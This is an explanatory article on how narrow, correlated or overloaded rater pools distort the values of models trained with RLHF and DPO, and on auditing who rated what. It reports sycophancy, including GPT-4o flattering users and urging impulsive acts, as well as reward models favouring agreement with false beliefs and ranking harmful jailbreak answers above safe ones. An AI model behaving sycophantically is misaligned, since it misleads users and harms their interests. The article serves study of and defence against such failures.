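# How narrow or overloaded rater pools can distort the values of AI models trained on human preferences, and how to check

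## How human ratings shape a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage it can continue any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add those tendencies in a second stage, called post-training, which relies partly on human judgement. Companies pay people, known as raters, to read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one. The best-known way to train on these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model to produce answers that raters would probably prefer.

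Developers ask raters to compare answers because they cannot write down a formula for a good one. Comparisons are also practical because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. However, the raters' mistakes and habits go into the training along with their good judgement.

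### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user writes that she has taken an antidepressant for a year, feels well and wants to stop. The model produces two answers. Answer A explains that people usually lower the dose gradually, describes the withdrawal symptoms to watch for and suggests involving the doctor who prescribed it. Answer B declines to discuss doses and tells her to see her doctor. A rater who has the developer's written instructions reads both answers and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together make one item of preference data.

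Raters can read only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot will ever write, so the developer next trains a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which predicts how well raters would like the answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

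$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices more likely. If a rater chose A but the reward model at first scores A one point below B, the model assigns that choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is 1.31. Scoring A one point above B cuts the penalty to 0.31.

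The formula has no term for truth or for the user's interests. A rater may pick A because it is accurate, longer or kinder in tone, and the reward moves in the same direction each time. Training also mostly ignores how strongly the rater prefers A. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss for training.

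In the last step, the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. Raters take no part in this step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the final step.

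Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts away from the model it started as. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because an unrestrained chatbot can collapse into a few high-scoring answers. A setting called β controls the penalty's weight. The chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for that answer.

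Suppose raters pick the more forthcoming answer 70% of the time across many prompts like the one about the antidepressant. The reward gap that fits those choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting model gives either kind of answer equally often, the ideal chatbot gives the forthcoming one 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5 and 97% when β is 0.25. Real training does not reach the ideal exactly, and real models choose among far more than two answers. Still, a light enough penalty can turn a 70% majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

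Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. The method, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, expresses an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the chatbot in training makes that answer than the starting model does. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a single quantity that the developer can optimise directly. DPO relies on the same preference data as a reward model and, in its standard form, on the same assumption about what a choice means.

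### What "model values" means

Model values are the trade-offs a trained model makes consistently, such as between caution and helpfulness or between agreement and accuracy. The term describes the model's behaviour, whether or not it has inner convictions.

The antidepressant comparison is value-laden. Two well-informed doctors could disagree about which answer is better, because they may weigh the user's independence differently against the risk that she misuses the advice. Other comparisons are factual. If a user on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, an answer warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding is better than one that says yes, whatever the rater thinks.

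Even factual comparisons can shape a model's values. If raters who cannot check the pharmacology tend to pick whichever answer sounds surer, training on their mistakes teaches the model to favor confidence over accuracy. Comparisons also only rank answers relative to each other. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is not necessarily correct, since both may be wrong.

InstructGPT tended to hedge, a habit it may have learned from human ratings. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions, which had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. On that account, the raters followed the instructions, the reward model learned the pattern, and InstructGPT then hedged even on questions with a fairly obvious answer.

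### Who the raters are

InstructGPT's rater pool (everyone whose judgements went into the dataset) was about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Some of the pool's narrowness was deliberate, because the researchers chose raters partly by testing how well they recognised sensitive or harmful material and partly by how often they agreed with the researchers themselves.

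These raters agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. A rater typically ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, so one person's reading of one prompt could supply 6 to 36 training comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of people, working for pay under instructions from OpenAI, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

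By 2026 that arrangement had ended, and brokers stood between the AI developers and a much larger workforce. The news site bianet names Mercor, Surge and Scale AI's Outlier among the platforms that recruit lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists to write difficult prompts and grade the answers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

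Specialists are only part of this market. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS on pay in the industry, cites Mercor's own figures, which put average pay at $111 an hour on its platform, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. A developer can buy opinions from doctors or laypeople at very different prices, and a model may be trained on both.

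Raters' work has changed too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows a former freelance reporter (pseudonym Katya) through two Mercor projects. On the first, she and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. On the second, she scored real conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

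A rubric is a list of criteria that records an expert's judgement of what makes, for example, a good financial analysis or a good piece of advertising copy. The expert makes that judgement once, and the developer can apply it to any number of answers. Anything the expert leaves out is missing from every score based on the rubric.

### Where human ratings still matter

AI feedback and automatically checkable rewards have replaced some of the raters' work. In AI feedback, a language model compares responses under written guidance. With checkable rewards, a program runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution, so nobody has to give an opinion. Checkable rewards began with mathematics and programming, and xAI reported that it had extended such data to many more domains for its model Grok 4.

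Developers still use people's judgments. In its system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The same document describes post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic therefore uses human choices alongside a written description of the intended behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning on both human and synthetic reward signals.

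Human ratings are still needed mostly for questions that no program can settle. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts mathematics problems and software tests with questions such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* likewise recommends preference pairs for subjective preferences that are hard to define through labels. Most questions about a model's values are of this kind, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with a patient who wants to stop her medication.

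The influence of the human data is much harder to determine. The model cards list the types of data used but not their proportions, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

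Companies also pay raters to judge models without using the ratings for training. For example, Mercor's AI Productivity Index scores models in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking, using tasks and rubrics that the company's contractors helped write (Fortune, 2026). When a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the company may be collecting training data or only comparing two versions of the model, and the user cannot tell which.

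Faulty ratings can change how a model behaves if they are used to train it, but ratings used only for evaluation affect what people believe about the model, at least until a developer uses the scores to decide which version to release. Evidence that raters misjudge answers in an evaluation therefore does not show that any model has learned from those errors.

InstructGPT's raters both supplied training data and evaluated the final model. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The researchers also hired a separate group who supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. This offers some reassurance that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But the second group came from the same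 vendors, and any taste the two groups shared would have raised the model's score with both.

The ratings themselves may be faulty for three reasons. Raters may lack the expertise a question needs, as someone with no medical training might when comparing the two answers about warfarin. They may work too fast or for too long to read both answers properly. And they may come from such a narrow part of society that their shared view of, say, how much a patient should decide for herself is mistaken for everyone's.

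## Which rating errors survive averaging and training

Lack of expertise, haste and a narrow pool can all produce bad ratings. How much these ratings distort the model depends largely on whether raters err in the same direction, because the reward model learns patterns that run through the preference data. Random errors mostly cancel out over many ratings, but a bias shared by many raters in a pool remains however many ratings the developer collects.

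### Random error

If careful raters pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, the reward gap between the answers is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If rushing makes the same raters choose at random in 30% of comparisons, they pick the better answer 78% of the time and the gap falls to 1.27. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin. The developer can offset part of the loss with a smaller penalty β, because the trained chatbot's behaviour depends on the reward gap divided by β.

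Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a more general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If raters' errors are random and independent, with the same spread for every answer, then with enough comparisons the reward model ranks the answers by their true average value. The guarantee doesn't hold when some answers are harder to judge than others.

Averaging out rating errors can take many comparisons. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated how many ratings of a single pair are needed to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of raters who prefer one answer. When that share is between 30% and 70%, this takes 28 to 97 ratings, depending on the confidence required. Public datasets usually have one rating per pair, as did most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

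In practice, most of the averaging happens across prompts, inside the reward model. The reward for caution depends on thousands of comparisons in which one answer is more cautious than the other, even if only one person rated each comparison. One rater's mistake on one prompt therefore has little effect, but the reward model learns habits that raters repeat from prompt to prompt.

### When raters can judge style but not correctness

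Random error can still change what a model values if it affects how raters judge one quality of an answer but not another. Suppose raters see two kinds of comparison. In the first kind, one answer is right and the other is wrong, but both have the same tone. Raters who know the subject pick the right answer 90% of the time, and the others choose at random. In the second kind, both answers are equally accurate but one sounds more confident, and all raters pick the confident one 60% of the time.

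| Raters who can check correctness | Right answer chosen | Reward for correctness | Reward for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.41 |

If the reward model adds the two rewards together, it scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one once fewer than a quarter of the raters can check the facts. This happens even though nobody in the pool prefers wrong answers. The uninformed raters' mistakes about correctness are purely random, so they weaken the reward for correctness but leave the reward for confidence at full strength. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would only make the estimate of 0.16 more precise, and a lighter penalty would magnify both rewards together.

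*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers the starting model was already more likely to produce, even when the answers are matched on correctness. A rater pool that cannot check the facts may therefore push a model towards conventional wording as well as a confident tone.

### Raters who err together

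Averaging works best when raters err independently. Raters who share a vendor, a training course or a hometown may make the same mistake on the same item. Let each rater's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of the average of *m* ratings has *m* terms of σ² and *m*(*m*−1) terms of ρσ², all divided by *m*²:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

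The average of *n* independent ratings would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is 40/4.9, or about 8. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, the standard error of the share preferring one answer is about 8 percentage points with 40 independent raters and 17.5 points with these correlated ones. Hiring more people of the same kind soon adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Hiring from unrelated groups helps much more. Forty raters in five such groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, are equivalent to about 24 independent raters.

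Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and get an effective number of 48. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the value of 0.1 is illustrative and the true figure could be well above or below it.

Correlated errors make the pool's average less precise, but a shared bias shifts the value it converges to. If every rater is 10 percentage points too likely to pick the confident answer, the average is 10 points too high whether there are 40 raters or 40,000. A bias that affects only some ratings shifts the average proportionally less. If distress or fatigue shifts a fifth of the ratings by 15 points, the overall average shifts by 3, whether or not the affected raters' errors are correlated.

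A developer who looks only at how often raters agree can miss a shared prejudice, because raters with a strong common prejudice agree often, just as well-informed raters do. For example, two raters who each independently pick the confident answer 90% of the time, for no good reason, agree on 82% of items, compared with 50% for two raters who toss coins.

### How training enlarges a small preference

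A light penalty can turn a 70% majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour, and it can also make a much weaker preference conspicuous. Take the raters who pick the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward gap of ln 1.5, and suppose that only 10% of the starting model's answers are confident. After the usual reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$, the share of confident answers becomes

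$$\frac{0.1\times 1.5^{1/\beta}}{0.1\times 1.5^{1/\beta}+0.9}$$

This is about 14% at β = 1, 20% at β = 0.5, 36% at β = 0.25 and 86.5% at β = 0.1. Even the 3-point shift in the previous example, which turns an even split into 53 to 47, would raise the share of confident answers from 10% to 27% at β = 0.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the optimal chatbot gives the top-scoring answer every time, and the minority's preferences disappear from its behaviour.

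The calculation rests on three assumptions, and real training departs from each. One is that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly. A real reward model generalises from limited data and may assign too little or too much reward to confidence. Such errors grow as a model is optimised harder against the reward model. In synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger reference reward model had begun to fall.

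The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Developers usually stop before then, which leaves the chatbot closer to its starting point. Finally, the calculation assumes that the two kinds of answer differ only in confidence. If confident answers are wrong more often and the raters can tell, the reward for correctness favors the less confident answers.

These departures are too large for 86.5% to serve as a forecast for any real model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training does not always narrow a model's answers, and that some models end up more varied than the data they should match. In real models, a consistent preference in the ratings still makes the preferred kind of answer more common, other things being equal.

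### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. It is the best-studied case of this kind of amplification. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact expression for how much training changes it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $M_0$ the average over the rest and $Z$ the average over all of them. Training to the optimum changes the share of agreeing answers by

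$$\frac{p(1-p)(M_1-M_0)}{Z}$$

The formula holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks, so it can be checked against the confidence example. At β = 1, it gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.5 − 1)/1.05, or 4.3 percentage points, from 10% to just over 14%.

Because of the factor *p*(1−*p*), training barely changes a model that already corrects the user nearly every time. The averages $M_1$ and $M_0$ are a bigger problem, because exponentials give great weight to extreme scores. Under a heavy penalty, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average. Under a light penalty, it can rise even when corrections score better on average, as long as a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a lightly optimised model and then rise as training continues.

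Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices accurately, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of raters picking the agreeing answer in those comparisons.

The type of answer that wins more often can still get the lower reward on average. Suppose agreeing answers beat correcting ones 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the error is glaring. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model favours correction on average. Raters who slightly favour agreement may therefore do no harm if they strongly reject it in the worst cases.

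To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and rarer on the rest.

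So optimisation strengthened whichever tendency the reward already had, and on most of these prompts that tendency was to correct the user. The experiment is good evidence that rewards shape behaviour, but weaker evidence about raters, because it measured the finished reward models and not the ratings they were trained on. A reward model could score agreement highly because its raters did, or because it generalised badly from sound ratings.

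Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief can stop training from increasing sycophancy. By the same mathematics, the smallest penalty that does this is β ln($M_1/M_0$). In the confidence example, this is ln 1.5 at every β, exactly the reward that the raters' habit added. But agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a model can endorse a belief through selective framing without ever saying "you're right", and training would reward any endorsement the detector missed.

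Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. A chatbot's users judge answers to their own prompts, whereas paid raters often judge answers to prompts written by strangers.

### User feedback and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

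OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the table of correctness and confidence above, in that a tendency can take over without growing stronger, because whatever opposed it has weakened.

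The tests before release mostly missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. A trial that asks users what they like cannot reliably detect that a model is too eager to please them. Any check has the same weakness if its judges share the bias of the people who supplied the training data.

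The episode is the clearest public case of human feedback pushing a widely used model in an unwanted direction, but it doesn't isolate the cause. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each of several changes, including to memory and data freshness, "may have played a part". It published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. The case does show that a bias in feedback can get through training and testing at a large company. But because the feedback came from users rather than paid raters working under instructions, it doesn't show how strong such a bias is in a rater pool.

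### One reward model for groups that disagree

Sometimes the problem is a pool containing several groups with different views, which the reward model has to combine into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the rater's identity, but also the rater's mood and the version of the instructions in use.

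Researchers have proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, a standard reward model in effect ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that this result holds given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count takes no account of how much anyone cares. One of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples is a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to university and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that four pupils from wealthy families and one from a poor family judge three answers, and that each answer has the following value to them:

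| Answer | Value to each of 4 wealthy pupils | Value to 1 poor pupil | Average value | Average chance of beating the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 80% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

The grant is worth the most on average, but the reward model ranks it last. No comparison would change if the grant were worth 2,000 to the poor pupil instead of 20, and adding more pupils in the same proportions wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in general no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

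The exact voting rule depends on how the developer collects the data. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that when a single rater judges each pair of answers, RLHF respects head-to-head majorities, so an answer that beats every other one ranks first. In the table, that answer is still the essay tips.

Hidden context also has measurable effects in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, compared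 with 52% for the model trained on the helpfulness half and 25% for the model trained on both.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range signals disagreement among the raters. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of this model scored the harmful answer higher on only 13% of the jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method needs no record of which instruction each rater followed. But judging by the bottom of the range is deliberately pessimistic, and would also mark down an answer that a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes.

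Forcing raters to choose one answer can hide agreement as well as strength of feeling. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges, so picking one winner would discard at least one other answer that most judges accepted. Chance alone could produce that figure, since participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study's written justifications are better evidence that the discarded answers made sense to people.

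Raters who care a great deal about a choice pick the same answer nearly every time, while those who hardly care pick almost at random, so a rater's consistency reveals something about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much this helps. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any permitted chatbot could give its users to the average value that the method's chatbot gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the possible value.

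Suppose users value answers from 0 to 1 and would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. About 10.5% of them value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.05. The minority's near-certain votes and the majority's near-random ones cancel, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. The data therefore can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though it is worth 2.3 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34 at this level of consistency.

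Nash learning from human feedback achieves that bound. It works without a single reward, searching instead for a chatbot that no permitted rival would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF and DPO do worse. Their distortion could be as high as 5.5 at the same level of consistency if the chatbot may drift any distance from its starting model, and it can grow exponentially as users become more consistent if that drift is limited.

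The bad cases arise when the compared answers differ from those the chatbot can give. For example, nearly every comparison might include an answer C that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model would then score A and B mainly by how often raters prefer each to C. A tiny minority who strongly favor B can raise its score above A's, even though the average user values A far more. Training can't move the chatbot far enough from the starting model to give C, so it steers the chatbot to B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model.

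All these figures are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons. They found that Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. This fell to 1.08 when the system knew which group each person belonged to and could serve each group differently.

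## Finding out who rated what

An audit starts with a record that links every rating to a rater, because whether rating errors cancel out or add up depends on who made them. Training a reward model requires only the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice. If a developer keeps nothing else, nobody can later tell whether four people or 40 produced the dataset.

### The audit record

The record needs one row per rating, including ratings that never reached training. Each row should hold these fields:

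| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymous rater number, the same on every project | Counting each person's contribution and comparing raters with themselves and each other |
| Time and duration | Finding ratings too quick for anyone to have read both answers |
| Position in the shift | Comparing the start and end of the same person's working day |
| Order of the answers on screen | Separating a preference for an answer from a habit of picking the first one |
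| Qualifications and how someone verified them | Comparing specialists with other raters on questions in their field |
| Language and country | Checking that raters read the prompt's language well, and comparing regions |
| Voluntary background data, such as age | Comparing social groups and reweighting the pool |
| Skips | Seeing which questions raters avoid, and who is left to answer them |
| Instruction version | Separating a change in the raters from a change in what the company told them |
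| Removal from the dataset, with the reason | Checking whether the cleaning itself biased the data |

The method of verification matters because a platform may take a claimed degree on trust, as Scale AI did with some of its raters.

Developers can easily lose the ratings they remove. Suppose raters split evenly over 10,000 comparisons between a cautious answer and a forthcoming one. Reviewers then discard 5% of the choices for the cautious answer and 20% of the choices for the forthcoming one, because more of those look careless to them. Of the 8,750 ratings that remain, 54% favour caution, although the raters were evenly split. Removals can be extensive. Lambert says that under a typical contract, a vendor delivers ratings in weekly batches over six weeks, and he expects developers to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

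It also helps to record whether the rater wrote the prompt, since writing it may strengthen the bias towards agreement. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write prompts and rate answers. Splitting the jobs is hard in long conversations because somebody has to read each answer and reply to it immediately.

A developer that buys ratings should write these fields into the contract. Otherwise the vendor may keep them to itself or never collect them.

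### How concentrated the ratings are

The first thing to calculate from the record is how evenly the work was spread. If rater *i* supplied a share $p_i$ of the ratings, the effective number of raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If 100 raters contribute equally, the effective number of raters is 100. If ten of them instead supply 60% of the ratings (6% each) and the other ninety supply 40% (about 0.44% each), the squared shares add up to 0.036 + 0.0018 = 0.0378. The effective number is then 1/0.0378, or about 26.

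The lower that number is, the more one person's habits can matter. Suppose each rater's lean towards or away from confident answers is independent of the others', with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The dataset's average lean then has a standard deviation of 1 point if all 100 raters contribute equally, and 1.9 points in the concentrated pool. The formula accounts only for unequal workloads. If the raters' errors also have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number drops from 26 to about 7.5.

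The effective number of raters can be high for the whole dataset but very low for one subject. If one doctor supplies 80% of the medical ratings and four others supply 5% each, the effective number for medicine is 1.5, however many people rated everything else. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for each subject and language. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts prompts or comparisons. Raters who rank more answers per prompt supply more comparisons, so two people who handled the same number of prompts may have very different shares of the training data.

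Rater ID numbers can also mislead, because they identify accounts, not people. Two people who share an account look like one prolific rater, and someone with two accounts looks like two raters.

High concentration is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are bad, since the ten busiest raters may also be the best. If their habits differ from everyone else's, the developer can reweight the data so that each rater counts equally. In the example, with 100,000 ratings, this raises the effective number of raters from 26 to 100. Random error rises to the level expected from about 49,000 equally weighted ratings, because the ninety occasional raters now have most of the weight. That is usually a good trade in a dataset this large, unless the occasional raters are also the careless ones.

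### What researchers report about their raters

Published research rarely contains enough information for these calculations. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited how language technology papers describe the people who label or judge their data. They searched titles and abstracts from six major publication venues for 34 terms, such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation". They found 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 and counted the 2,667 tasks in them separately, since one paper may use different people for different tasks.

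A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test the model, the researchers and their colleagues worked through 41 other papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working independently matched each other (79.2%).

For 90.4% of tasks, papers stated how they recruited people, and for 86.0% they stated how many items those people labelled. They released usable instructions for only 34.1%, gave the raters' language proficiency for 24.0% and mentioned training for 18.7%.

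The 86.5% figure for expertise is misleadingly high because it includes tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Papers stated a level of expertise for only about 47% of tasks. Expertise was also hard to classify, and two human readers agreed only 52% of the time.

Even in 2022–2025, papers reported the number of items per rater for only 25% of tasks, raters' gender for 8% and their age for 7%. Readers can sometimes work out the average workload from other figures, but an average doesn't show whether a few people did most of the rating.

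In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and the people who labelled it. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it improved more slowly after the checklist was introduced. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from the checklist, although a comparison over time can't show what would have happened without it. They also found that papers that use people to evaluate a model's output report less than papers that use them to build a dataset.

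The audit covers research papers, not the private preference data of AI companies. Researchers may have attended to a detail that their paper omits, but readers can't check. The true rates may be lower, since the keyword search favoured papers that draw attention to their human raters.

### What developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI published how many raters InstructGPT had, where they lived, how the company had selected them and how often they agreed. Its recent disclosures contain much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on data of this kind, which say that the company and its vendors create data to improve the model and that "experienced professionals" helped to create examples of real-world knowledge work. OpenAI doesn't give the number of raters or their countries, qualifications or workloads.

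Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data and mentions datasets that come directly from Google's workforce, but doesn't describe that workforce. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, including image models and the smaller Flash models, so a reader can't tell whether the same people rated all of them. In its notice on model training, Anthropic explains that human reviewers judge several responses for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but it doesn't describe the reviewers.

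System cards and model cards seldom supply the missing information. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the think tank Open Future, quotes the passages on training data from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 cards and calls both very brief.

Public datasets could in principle reveal more, because outsiders can analyse the ratings. Lambert says the largest recent releases of human preference data for language models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. He adds that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data, so a developer who wants to publish it may have to negotiate for permission.

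### What the law requires

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires generative AI developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve items listed in *California Civil Code section 3111*, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection and whether the developer bought or licensed them. For labelled data, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". A developer could meet this requirement by writing that the labels record which of two answers people preferred. The section doesn't require developers to say who those people were.

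OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information from "human trainers and researchers" but doesn't discuss labels. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared it with Anthropic's filing and found that both companies give general categories of data, including data from human evaluators, without identifying any specific dataset.

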